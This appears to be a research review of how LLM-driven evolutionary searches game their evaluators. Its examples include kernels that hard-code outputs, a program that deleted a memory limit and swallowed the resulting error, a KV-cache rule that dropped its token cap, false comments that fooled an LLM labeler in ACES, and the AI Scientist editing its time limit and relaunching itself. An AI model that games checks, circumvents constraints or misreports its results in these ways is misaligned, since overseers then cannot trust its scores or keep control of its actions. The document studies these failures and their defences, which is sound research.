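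The search started from an existing design, the attention probe, which gives some parts of the prompt more weight than others. AlphaEvolve varied the code that defined the design, so the search selected a probe architecture and did not change Gemini's weights. The score combined the rates of false alarms and missed attacks. Resampling gave an estimated probability above 95% that one of the resulting probes outperformed the other baselines. Kramár and colleagues describe these results as early but positive. In their main comparison, they single out a design they devised themselves.

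As in the merging searches, part of any such gain may be luck, because a probe's accuracy varies considerably with the random numbers it starts training from. Suppose a search compares 1,000 equally good designs, and the random errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. On average, the top-scoring design will appear about 1.6 points better than it is.

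New data may also differ in kind from the data used in the search. The training and validation data contained short prompts and some conversations but no very long prompts, partly because training on long ones would have made the AlphaEvolve search require much more compute. The test data added long prompts and known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

If a probe averages its scores over all the words in a prompt, and one word scores 10 while the rest score 0, the result is 1 for a ten-word prompt but 0.001 for a 10,000-word prompt. A probe that takes the maximum score gives 10 for both. A search that scores probes only on short prompts gives the maximum little advantage over the average, though Kramár and colleagues found that designs like it work better on long prompts.

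Separate test data can expose both problems, and Kramár and colleagues kept all prompts in the three sets distinct. As with merging, separate data would not expose gaming that exploits a flaw shared by the search score and the final test, such as correct answers left in memory where a probe's code could read them.

Kramár and colleagues also report early success in using AlphaEvolve for automated red teaming, the search for attacks that a monitor misses. This search could be gamed by prompts that go undetected because they no longer ask for anything harmful, so the evaluator has to check that each prompt is still an attack.

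## Evolved GPU kernels and systems code

Researchers also use evolutionary search to speed up software, including the software that runs AI models. A computer can confirm that a cap set is valid by checking every pair of points, but it can't confirm that a faster program still works by checking every input, because there are too many. The evaluator measures speed on every run but tests correctness on only a few examples, so a program can get faster by skipping work that those examples don't test.

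### Why speed is hard to score

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. Few programmers can write good ones in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, so there is a strong incentive to automate the work.

The usual evaluator runs a new kernel and a reference version, typically written with the PyTorch library, on the same random inputs. It rejects the kernel if the outputs differ too much. Otherwise the score is the speed-up,

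$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{new}}},$$

where $T$ is running time.

The evaluator has to allow a small error when it compares a kernel's outputs with the reference implementation's, because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and the allowed error is 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. A badly written reference can also distort the score by making an ordinary kernel look exceptional.

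### The AI CUDA Engineer and robust-kbench

In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind two of the merging searches described earlier, released the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search in which language models write the kernels. Outsiders soon showed that its evaluator had accepted faulty kernels and that some of the advertised speed-ups were not real.

Later that year, the same six researchers published a revised search and a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They cite their earlier system when listing ways language models cheat on kernels. Some kernels skip operations that look redundant. Others hard-code answers for particular inputs, or rely on properties of the weights that hold only in the test case.

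The revised search first translates PyTorch code into a working CUDA kernel. In each round, several language models propose eight new versions. Their prompts contain up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest. Other language models review the eight proposals, and the four with the best reviews run on a real GPU and enter the archive. The researchers estimate that language model fees are about $5 per kernel.

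They first tried this search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for kernels written by language models. The average speed-up was 3.13x, well ahead of Kevin-32B, a model that another team had trained with reinforcement learning to write kernels. Much of the gain came from flaws in the benchmark, and without the flawed tasks the average speed-up was 1.49x.

The published list of flawed tasks has 88 entries. Lange and colleagues excluded tasks whose outputs were all close to zero, barely changed with the input, or were nearly uniform. They also used a language model to find tasks with inefficient reference code. Inefficient code is the only problem listed for most of the 88. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 doesn't measure cheating alone, because some of the excluded kernels may be correct programs that only had to beat a slow reference.

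One of the two examples printed by Lange and colleagues shows the difference. The task is to multiply a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. If the diagonal entries are 2 and 3, the result is the second matrix with its first row doubled and its second row tripled. The evolved kernel used this shortcut and the reference did not, so the evolved kernel ran 51 times as fast. They present this as a cheating kernel, but the shortcut is mathematically correct, and the speed-up is inflated mainly because the reference is inefficient.

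However, the kernel's code, as printed, writes zeros past the end of a row when the row's length is not a multiple of 128, which can overwrite the start of the next row. KernelBench tests each task at only one input size, so a kernel can pass even if it fails at other sizes.

The second example reached a speed-up of 124. Its task ends with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

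$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

In this task, each list had a single entry, so that entry's share was always 1, and the remaining steps turned that 1 into a fixed number. The evolved kernel wrote that number directly. Its source code still contains the long calculation that should come first, but the result doesn't affect the output.

This kernel gives the right answer for every input of the tested shape, so additional random inputs of that shape would not have exposed it. It is still gaming, because the benchmark was meant to measure how quickly a kernel performs the whole calculation. One such kernel can also distort a summary, since raising a single speed-up from 1 to 124 adds about 0.6 to a plain average over 200 tasks.

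For robust-kbench, Lange and colleagues wrote new tasks based on common neural networks. They tested each kernel with several input sizes and starting weights, and measured its running time in more than one way. On these tasks, the search found kernels that computed a network's output up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's standard versions. Gains were smaller for the backward pass, the calculation used to adjust the weights during training.

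Even these kernels did not always keep their advantage. The search tested correctness at several sizes but measured speed at only one. Kernels for two simpler operations became relatively slower at other sizes, which is overfitting rather than gaming. A more complex kernel for an image-recognition network kept its gains.

The language models that review proposals look for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numbers. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, they were right 73–82% of the time. For tasks that compute a network's output, they raised the share of working kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. Checking only for these errors would give no grounds to reject the fixed-answer kernel, which ran and returned the right numbers.

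### Comparing a kernel with the hardware's limit

The fixed-answer kernel was suspiciously fast, and a researcher can check for that without knowing how a kernel cheats. A processor can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data. If a task needs $F$ calculations and must move $B$ bytes, its running time can't be shorter than

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{F}{P}, \frac{B}{W}\right),$$

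where $P$ is the processor's peak calculation rate and $W$ is the rate at which it moves data. A task that moves 6 gigabytes on a chip with a rate of 3,000 gigabytes per second needs at least 2 milliseconds. A kernel that finishes in 0.1 milliseconds must have left something out.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built by a team at NVIDIA, that revises a kernel over repeated attempts. The team compares each kernel's running time with this limit. They also give a language model reviewer a structured description of the work the kernel should perform, so that the reviewer can look for missing steps as well as errors.

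They tested the agent on 59 KernelBench problems with three OpenAI models and found that, without these checks, the reported speed-ups would have been up to 1.9 times too high. GPT-5-mini, the weakest of the three, achieved a best overall speed-up of 1.56x.

The limit depends on how much work someone counts as necessary. Multiplying a 4,000-by-4,000 diagonal matrix by an ordinary matrix of the same size takes 64 billion multiplications with full matrix multiplication, but 16 million with the shortcut. A researcher who counted 64 billion might reject a correct kernel for being impossibly fast. The limit also misses a kernel that skips part of the work but is otherwise slow, so the reviewer is needed to catch it.

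### Load balancing across processors

Two open-source tools have made this kind of search widely available. OpenEvolve reimplements AlphaEvolve's main loop, keeping programs in separate islands and usually calling a language model once per new candidate. In the comparison in *Let the Barbarians In*, it did not require programs to pass a separate correctness test before entering the archive.

ShinkaEvolve, by Lange and two co-authors, favors parent programs that are novel or have few offspring, and builds only on programs that pass a correctness test. Every ten rounds, a language model summarizes which strategies have worked and adds recommendations to later prompts.

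In *Let the Barbarians In* (December 2025), a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested both programs on ten problems in computer systems, such as scheduling jobs and routing data. They also tested GEPA, which relies more on written reflection about earlier results. Each search ran for 100 rounds, and the team repeated each setting three times. Most searches took a few hours and cost less than $30.

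One problem concerned mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks called experts. Some experts are much busier than others, so operators make extra copies of the busy ones. A balancing program then assigns all the copies to many processors. Its score was the average of how evenly it spread the work and how quickly it produced the arrangement.

ShinkaEvolve found a program that assigns experts to processors in 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for an unpublished program from a leading AI company and 693 for an open-source one. All three spread the work about equally well. The evolved program sorts the experts by load and deals them out in a zigzag. With four processors and eight experts whose loads run from 8 down to 1, it deals the first four experts from left to right and the next four from right to left. Each processor then gets a total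 load of 9 (8 + 1, 7 + 2, 6 + 3 and 5 + 4).

A candidate for the same problem scored well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. This left much less work to spread evenly, but a model that can't use 97% of its experts is badly damaged. The evaluator measured balance but didn't check that every expert was still available. The Berkeley team fixed this by requiring at least one copy of each expert. They don't report how many candidates used the trick.

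### Whole-file rewrites and small edits

Two other candidates depended on what the language model was allowed to edit. In one problem, the program had to place AI models on GPUs without exceeding the GPUs' memory. OpenEvolve let the language model rewrite the whole file, and one rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit.

That should have stopped the program. In Python, using a variable that doesn't exist raises an exception, an error that ends the run unless the program catches it. The rewritten program caught the exception and carried on, so the failed memory check had no effect and the placement went ahead, a clear case of constraint circumvention.

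The second problem was to copy data to several cloud regions as cheaply as possible, and the model was supposed to improve only the function that chose the routes. When it was allowed to rewrite the whole file, it produced a program that left out some of the data, and the apparent cost fell by 90%.

The Berkeley team uses these two cases to illustrate its finding that whole-file rewrites lead to more and subtler gaming than small edits do. A plausible explanation is that small edits apply only inside a marked block of code, so a memory limit outside that block stays in place, while a rewrite replaces the whole file, including any checks and limits in it.

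However, the evidence for the difference in frequency is thin. The team gives examples but no rates, and doesn't describe an experiment that changed only the type of edit. Its published OpenEvolve settings disable whole-file rewrites, so the two cases presumably come from other runs. The team also mentions 420 search records that a language model sorted by type of failure, but doesn't report how many involved gaming or which type of edit preceded it.

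Limiting the model to small edits would not have prevented every case, because a change of a few lines inside the permitted block could still give most experts zero weight. Closing that loophole required a condition on the output, while the memory limit had to be protected from the model's edits. For the missing data, either restricting edits or checking that every region had received all the data should have worked.

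In another problem from the study, a permitted edit made the results much worse. The search was meant to improve a team of language model agents that write software together, and an automatic judge penalized the team's failures, including failures of verification. The first two rounds of changes raised the share of programs that worked from 40% to 47% and then 53%. In the third round, the researchers let the search change the number and types of agents, and it removed the agent responsible for verification. This avoided penalties for poor verification, but the share of working programs fell to 30%.

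The Berkeley team recommends starting with small edits and allowing whole-file rewrites only when the search needs more variety. If some code doesn't need to evolve, researchers should move it out of the file before switching. Limiting the number of changed lines might also help. The team compares this limit to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which keeps a trained model close to the original. The comparison is weaker here because a small edit can greatly change what a program does, such as deleting the one line that sets a memory limit.

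### Deciding what a language model should forget

A language model's KV cache stores intermediate results for every token the model has processed. For long texts, this cache can take up as much memory as the model's weights. One remedy is to discard the results for less important tokens, but it is hard to tell which ones those are.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for a rule for discarding tokens from a model's KV cache. Each candidate contained one function that scored the tokens and another that chose which to keep. The evaluator then measured how well the model answered questions after the rule discarded the other tokens.

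In one run, a mutation removed a short piece of code that limited how many tokens the program kept. Given a text of 1,000 tokens and a limit of 120, for example, the program should keep the 120 most important tokens, but without that code it would keep all 1,000. The model therefore answered as well as it would with a full cache, and the candidate received an artificially high compression score even though it hadn't compressed the cache.

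The evaluator measured the quality of the answers but did not enforce the limit that made the task difficult. Poudel and colleagues now require a rule that chooses individual tokens to return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats and no positions outside the text. Any candidate that breaks these conditions is invalid, however good its answers are. They repaired the evaluator rather than abandon the type of program they were searching for.

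The researchers abandoned much of their early work because the search had overfitted to mild compression, where a poor choice of tokens does little harm. The first four versions of the search scored candidates while discarding only 12% of the cache. The fourth reached 85.5 on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, but it fell about 40 points behind existing methods when the researchers discarded 83% of the cache.

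For the fifth version, they scored candidates at 83% and replaced all five of the measurements that the original rule had used. The resulting rule gives each token $t$ the score

$$s(t) = 0.55\,\text{local}(t) + 0.30\,\text{density}(t) + 0.15\,\text{maxhead}(t).$$

All three terms describe attention, the weight a model gives to one token when it processes another. The first measures attention from the last 32 tokens, the second averages attention over the token's neighborhood, and the third takes the strongest attention from any one group of the model's attention components. The rule averages these scores over blocks of 20 tokens and keeps the highest-scoring blocks.

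This rule appears to be a genuine solution. Poudel and colleagues compared it with five existing methods on two models, two text lengths and five compression levels. The rule came first in all 12 comparisons in which the methods discarded at least 75% of the cache. With 88% discarded, it scored 84.6 on one model with texts of about 4,000 tokens, while the best alternative scored 69.2. It did worse than some alternatives at understanding long documents, and the comparison excluded methods that read the text twice.

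The search contributed only modestly to the final result. The researchers had already redesigned the starting rule for the fifth version, and it scored about 91.2. Evolution adjusted two of the rule's three weights and raised the score to 91.4.

### A second agent that inspects candidates

Each of these repairs closed a loophole after someone had found it. Vesper, a system from the Japanese company NEC, tries to catch gaming while the search is running (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*). After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The search can't use a flagged program as a parent.

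The mutation operator is also an agent. It can read and edit files, run the evaluator and correct its mistakes before submitting a candidate. Each agent works in its own copy of the project, so agents running at the same time don't overwrite each other's files. An agent can still inspect the evaluation code in its copy.

The test problem was a packing puzzle rather than systems code. The task is to fit 26 circles that don't overlap into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634. The circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, which leads to a simple upper bound on the score:

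$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le \sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88.$$

Ishibashi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models with and without the inspector, and with and without a database that let agents look up earlier attempts. Every search had a budget of 40 million tokens. The table gives results from two runs per setting. The last column excludes scores above 3.

| Model writing the code | Database | Inspector | Candidates per run | Flagged | Best accepted score | Best valid score |
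|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | No | 452 | – | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |
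| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |

The inspector kept impossible scores out of the archive. Without it, searches with the stronger model accepted programs that reported a total radius of more than 10 billion. Inspection did not lead to better packings, however. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped the stronger model, but the best valid score was the same with and without it in one comparison and slightly lower with it in the other. With the weaker model, both scores were lower with inspection.

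One reason is that inspection uses part of the token budget. Searches with the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates when the inspector was on. On this problem, a rule that rejects any score above 2.88 would have caught the most extreme cases with almost no compute. The inspector would be more useful on problems with no known upper bound, or against cheats that raise the score by a believable amount.

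Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the inspector flagged honest programs or missed dishonest ones. It raised no false alarms on the weaker model's programs, since it flagged none of them, but this is little evidence of its accuracy on the stronger model's programs, of which it flagged 8 to 17%. If a fifth of those flags were wrong, the search would have lost up to about 3% of its candidates as possible parents, perhaps including some that looked suspicious because they were new.

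The team concludes that more capable models game their evaluators more often. The comparison covers only two models and one puzzle, so it is suggestive at best, and access to the project's files may matter as much as capability. The team also ran the stronger model through OpenEvolve, which asks for code in a single reply and gives the model no access to those files. Without an inspector, it produced about 1,500 candidates per run, and the highest score was 2.54142, well within the possible range.

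## Puzzle generation with a language model as judge

The program searches described so far mostly looked for one excellent result, such as a large cap set or a fast kernel. *ACES* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) instead searches for as many different kinds of programming puzzle as possible, using a language model to classify each one. The puzzles are meant as exercises for students and as problems for training and testing language models. In an early experiment, most of the apparent variety in the archive came from comments that misdescribed simple programs.

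### Sorting puzzles by skill

Each puzzle is a pair of Python functions. The first, `f`, tests a proposed answer, and the second, `g`, produces one. The pair is valid if `f(g())` is true. One puzzle asks for a string with 1,000 "o"s, no two adjacent, and its solution repeats "ho" 1,000 times. Running the code can confirm that the solution works, but not whether the puzzle is about counting, text or graphs.

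A language model, the labeler, makes that judgment. In the 2023 version it read each puzzle and marked which of ten skills, such as sorting or bit manipulation, someone would need to solve it. Ten yes-or-no marks give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and the archive has a cell for each, much like the grid in MAP-Elites. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a combination of skills at random as the target.
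2. Choose three example puzzles whose skills are closest to the target, two from earlier rounds and one from a collection written by people.
3. Show the examples to the generator, a language model, and ask for a new puzzle with the target skills.
4. Run the new puzzle and discard it if its solution fails.
5. Have the labeler list the puzzle's skills, and store it in the matching cell.

Any valid puzzle in a new cell counts as progress, even if it misses the target cell. The generator and the labeler are the same language model with different instructions. Its weights stay fixed, so the search selects only puzzles, and the labels determine which puzzles later serve as examples for the generator.

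A 2024 revision uses 20 skills and allows a puzzle at most five of them, which gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{20}{k} = 21{,}700$$

cells. It also rewards difficulty, measured by how rarely a language model solves the puzzle in 50 attempts. Each run started from 155 puzzles, made 6,400 attempts at new ones and filled up to 700 cells, about 3% of the total. That was far more than the methods Pourcel and colleagues compared it with, including one that mutated existing puzzles without a target.

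The puzzles were also hard. On average, eleven language models solved 60% of the problems in HumanEval+, a standard programming test, but only 19% of the puzzles from the strongest version of ACES.

### Comments that claimed missing skills

In one experiment, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. Dharna and colleagues report in their anthology that the generator began to put a detailed comment at the top of its code, listing advanced skills the puzzle supposedly required, such as tree traversal. The code itself was simple and unrelated. The labeler repeated the skills named in the comment, so the puzzle went into the cell for those skills. Most of the cells filled up this way.

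Suppose a puzzle requires a number greater than 5 and its solution returns 6. This puzzle belongs in one cell, however many times the generator writes it. But if a comment lists recursion and graph theory as required skills, a labeler that relies on comments will put the puzzle in the cell for those skills. Copies that differ only in their comments could fill all 1,024 cells, and every copy would still be valid because Python ignores comments when it runs a program.

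The false comments corrupted the record of each puzzle's type, which determines its cell in the archive. An archive's grid normally limits the damage from a cheating candidate by confining the cheat to one cell, but here each new false comment opened another cell. Because a search for variety favors candidates that look different from earlier ones, it favored keeping every version of the trick.

The small starting archive probably made this more likely. With only three puzzles, the closest example to a target such as "graphs and recursion" may involve neither skill, so the generator has little to copy except the skills' names. Once the labeler accepts a false comment, the puzzle can appear in a later prompt as an example of a graph puzzle, and the generator may imitate both its simple code and its confident comment.

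The trick seems more likely to have spread because it rarely failed than because it saved effort. A language model asked for a tree traversal puzzle can almost always write the words "tree traversal", but it can only sometimes write a working puzzle that needs the technique. Dharna and colleagues explain the trick as a way to avoid the computational effort of writing complex code, but nothing in the search penalized effort, and a long comment takes effort too.

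The 2024 paper mentions what it calls label hacking in preliminary experiments, but not that the archive began with three puzzles. Neither account gives the number of puzzles with false comments. The failure probably occurred in the ten-skill version, the one the anthology describes, since 6,400 attempts could not fill most of 21,700 cells.

### Repairing the labels

According to the anthology, the researchers fixed the problem by showing the labeler only the Python solution, without the generator's comments. In the 2024 paper, the labeler still gets a description of the puzzle, but a separate request to a language model produces it, and that request doesn't mention the target skills. Pourcel and colleagues claim only that this mitigates the problem.

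Both arrangements stop the generator from passing the list of target skills to the labeler in plain English, but it can still pass them through the code. It could name a function that adds two numbers `traverse_tree`, or write a program that builds a tree and never uses it. A researcher could test for misleading names by renaming every function and variable and checking whether the labels change. An unused tree is harder to catch because the code does contain a tree.

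One puzzle in the paper's appendix shows that code can mislead a labeler without being designed to. The puzzle's description mentions perfect squares and divisibility. Its test goes through the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 until it finds a perfect square, then checks whether the proposed answer is divisible by it. The first perfect square is 1, so every whole number passes. The printed solution still searches the list for a perfect square. A labeler that saw only this code could reasonably list number theory as a required skill, even though a solver could answer 7 without using any.

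Ordinary labeling errors also make the puzzles look more varied than they are. The team labeled 60 puzzles by hand and compared their labels with the model's. About 71% of the skills the model listed were correct, and it listed 75% of the skills it should have. Some mistakes came from reading the code too literally, such as calling a puzzle a set problem because the code used Python's `set` function.

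A puzzle's cell depends on all its labels, so one wrong label puts it in the wrong cell. If each listed skill has a 71% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a puzzle with two listed skills has both correct only about half the time ($0.71^2 \approx 0.50$). Even when both are correct, the labeler may have missed a third skill. Some of the 700 filled cells may therefore hold puzzles that belong in cells already occupied. Even errors that favor no particular trick can inflate the count, because a mislabeled copy of an old puzzle can land in an empty cell and be counted as new.

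Pourcel and colleagues raised this doubt themselves and checked the puzzles with two other models that ACES had not used. These were embedding models, which turn each program into a list of numbers so that similar programs get similar lists. For $n$ puzzles with lists $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the team calculated the average distance between pairs,

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}\right).$$

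ACES produced more varied puzzles than the other methods by this measure too, which is good evidence that the later runs were not just relabeling one program. The measure is less useful for checking individual labels, since two puzzles can be far apart and both be in the wrong cells. If the puzzles still contained comments, the embeddings would have reflected those as well as the code, so differences between comments would have added to the distance.

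### Whether the generator lied

Dharna and colleagues say that the generator was lying about the necessary skills and deceived the labeler. Its comments were certainly false, and the labeler accepted them. But lying normally also requires intending to make someone believe something false, and the evidence that the generator intended this is weak.

A simpler explanation is possible from the generator's instructions. The 2024 version lists the target skills, calls for a short description of each puzzle, and includes earlier puzzles with the skills the labeler had assigned to them, but it doesn't mention a labeler. A model that follows these instructions but can't write a suitable puzzle might restate the assignment in a comment and then write code that doesn't fulfill it. The first false comments could have come from such failed attempts. Selection then kept the attempts that reached new cells,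 and a model with fixed weights imitated them.

The 2023 paper instead describes the request as one for a puzzle that "would be labeled with the target semantic vector", meaning the target list of skills. If the generator's prompt used similar words, writing a misleading comment was one way to follow it exactly.

The comparison with the digital organisms that "played dead" has limits, because a language model was trained on a great deal of code and could probably recognize, if asked, that a program returning 6 does not traverse a tree. It may therefore have had the information needed to see that its comment was false, but that doesn't show that it used this information when it wrote the comment, or that it was trying to affect a label.

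Researchers could test for imitation by giving the same generator one prompt with honest examples and another with examples from the corrupted archive. If false comments appeared mainly with the second prompt, imitation would explain most of them. Researchers could also tell the generator that another model will label its work. If false comments then became more common, and the generator correctly identified them as false when asked separately, the case for deception would be stronger. Neither account reports such a test.

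The fix in either case would be to have the labeler judge a puzzle without relying on its author's claims. The cause matters more outside the search, because starting again with an empty archive would remove habits that came from the examples but not a tendency to mislead evaluators, which would still be in the generator's weights.

Even imitation could have lasting effects if someone trained a model on the results. In the 2023 version, Pourcel and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model with 3 billion weights on the generated puzzles to see whether more varied puzzles improved its problem solving. An archive of relabeled copies would train such a model repeatedly on the same few puzzles, and on false comments.

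### Scores, comparisons and vetoes

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators as lossy compression. A score or label discards most of what is true of an output, so a valid proof and an invented argument can receive the same score. The ACES labeler showed this weakness when it gave the same label to a real tree puzzle and a simple program with a false comment.

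Their survey is about training, in which a model's weights change in response to the judge. They argue that a model trained on a judge model's feedback takes on the judge's blind spots, and that the two can adapt to each other in ways that preserve them. ACES shows that a search can exploit a judge even when no weights change. Each version of ACES also uses a single model both to write and to label the puzzles (GPT-3.5 in 2023, Llama 3 70B in 2024), which adds another risk. If the model mistakes a simple loop for dynamic programming when it writes a puzzle, it may well make the same mistake when it labels one.

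The effect of a fooled judge on the output depends on what the system rewards. Dharna and colleagues recount a case from OpenAI in which a language model was trained by reinforcement learning, with another model's rating of how positive its text was as the reward. The trained model steered every story the researchers tried toward a wedding party. Anyone who read a few of those stories would notice the repetition. False variety is easier to miss, because the number of filled cells goes up and the comments on any two puzzles look different.

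Having the judge make comparisons instead of assigning scores may help. Dharna and colleagues report that Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for adversarial prompts, also came to exploit its scoring model, and that a judge that made comparisons was harder to exploit.

Comparison offers no protection if it is only a disguised score. Reward models, which rate outputs for reinforcement learning, commonly learn from pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula,

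$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

where $r$ is the score the model gives each output. If an exploit tricks the model into giving a bad output a 9 while a good one gets a 5, the formula gives the bad output a 98% chance of winning. A comparative judge has an advantage only if seeing both outputs together changes its assessment. It might notice, for example, that two supposedly different puzzles contain the same code.

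The 2025 and 2026 searches described earlier provide mixed evidence about language models as judges. AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that relied on cheap language models, while the reviewers in Sakana's revised kernel search and the inspector in Vesper helped keep out bad candidates.

The judges in the last two systems could only reject candidates. A faulty kernel that passed review still had to produce the right numbers on a real GPU, and ordinary code still scored any packing that passed inspection. ACES had a similar check on whether a solution worked, but none on which skills it needed. Pourcel and colleagues used a language model to identify the skills because writing code to recognize them seemed very difficult. A short program can detect whether a function calls itself, which would expose a comment that wrongly describes it as recursive, but it could not tell whether the puzzle has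 a simpler solution without recursion.

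## The AI Scientist and its time limit

The AI Scientist is a system that uses language models to do machine learning research, from the first idea to a finished paper. In some of its 2024 runs, when an experiment ran out of time, the language model edited the time limit instead of speeding up the experiment. The system's developers flagged this as a possible safety concern, and critics replied that it was an ordinary coding decision. These edits differ from most of the exploits in earlier sections because no search had selected for them.

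### From an idea to a reviewed paper

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe the first version, which Sakana AI built with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. It starts from a template, a small working experiment written by people. One template trains a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system then goes through four stages:

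1. **Ideas.** A language model reads the template and its own earlier ideas and proposes a new one, with a plan for testing it. It rates the idea for interest, novelty and feasibility, and a literature search removes ideas too similar to published work.
2. **Experiments.** Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on a language model, edits the template's code to test the idea. The system runs the edited code. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider gets the error message and can try again up to four times. Each idea gets up to five experiments.
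3. **Paper.** Aider writes the paper section by section from its notes and figures.
4. **Review.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores the paper using the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Lu and colleagues borrowed the first stage from open-ended search. The language model is the mutation operator for an archive of ideas, which can include review scores from finished papers. In the reported experiments, however, they generated ideas without waiting for reviews so that many could run in parallel. The reviews therefore had no effect on which ideas came next.

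Lu and colleagues ran each of three templates with four language models. The twelve runs covered 616 ideas and produced 290 finished papers, at about $10 to $15 per paper for the best models. Average review scores ranged from 2.0 to 4.1, and the best paper scored 6, about the average for an accepted NeurIPS paper. They compare the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it works, and they advise treating its papers as hints.

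At least one paper generated by the AI Scientist had a good idea. It proposed studying grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after memorizing its training data, by measuring how far the network can be compressed. According to Dharna and colleagues, a human team later published effectively the same idea, with more depth and better execution. The generated paper estimated compression by counting the weights above a threshold, and it included an invented plot.

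### The time limit, the relaunch and the checkpoints

In the second stage, Aider's job was to edit `experiment.py`. In the code the team released, a separate program runs this file and enforces the time limit, so changing a number in `experiment.py` would not extend the limit. Aider has no instruction to edit that program and apparently no access to it.

The published example of a time-limit edit seems to come from an earlier version of the code. It changes a timer in `experiment.py` that compares the current time with the experiment's start time. The released templates still record the running time in that file but don't enforce a limit there. In the earlier version, at least one limit was probably in the file the model had been told to edit.

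The experiment had timed out after 7,200 seconds (two hours). The model planned to raise the limit or add a way to handle timeouts, and its edit raised the limit from two hours to four. Lu and colleagues say that the system "attempted" such edits, which leaves open whether the experiments ran longer. If a second program also enforced a two-hour limit, the edit had no effect.

In another run, the model added a command to `experiment.py` that started `experiment.py` again. Each new copy started another, and the number of Python processes grew until someone intervened. The model had used `os.system`, a Python command that waits until the program it started has finished, so each copy would stay open waiting for the next and none would ever finish.

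According to the model's explanation, this would start the next experiment automatically when the current one ended. The instructions in the released code make that mistake easy. They state that "we" will run a certain command after each change, and then that the model's proposed change must use this command format. The first sentence means that the system will run the command, but a model could easily read the second as a request to put the command in the file.

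In the third incident, the model edited an experiment to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network's current weights, after every training step, and the files took up nearly a terabyte. A checkpoint of a small network with 10 million weights at 4 bytes each takes 40 megabytes, so 25,000 checkpoints would fill a terabyte.

Lu and colleagues give no rates for these incidents. They report the relaunch in "one run", the checkpoints in "another run" and the time-limit edits in "some cases". They also mention that the model occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries. Failed experiments were common, so the model had many error messages to respond to. In the twelve reported runs, only 317 of the 515 ideas that passed the novelty check got through their experiments. The incidents may have happened in earlier trials, though, so 515 is not a reliable denominator for estimating their rate.

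### Whether the model broke a rule

In its announcement, Sakana AI described the first two incidents under the heading "Bloopers" and presented them as the system's attempts to increase its chance of success by modifying its own code and "execution script". Lu and colleagues call the time-limit edits creative, but warn that bypassing an experimenter's constraints could have implications for AI safety. Some commentators went further and saw early signs of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources because resources help with almost any goal.

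A critic who examined the released code disagreed, arguing that the model broke no rule because its instructions never told it to leave the time limit alone. The critic also said that the model did not escape from a sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted code), because there was none, and that saving a checkpoint at every step was simply a mistake.

The published code changes support much of the first objection. Both edits are to the experiment file, which the model had been told to change, not to the program that ran it. The phrase "its own execution script" is therefore misleading. But the critic read the released instructions, and the time-limit edit seems to predate them. An earlier template could have contained a comment saying the limit was fixed.

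The developers have given conflicting accounts of how well the system was sandboxed. The 2024 paper says it had "minimal direct sandboxing", and Sakana AI's announcement recommends sandboxing as a remedy. In 2026, members of the same team told Dharna and colleagues that they had let the system run code "within a controlled sandbox". They may have been using "sandbox" loosely, for example to mean a machine set aside for the experiments. The 2024 statement is better evidence because the team wrote it closer to the events and it was unflattering to them.

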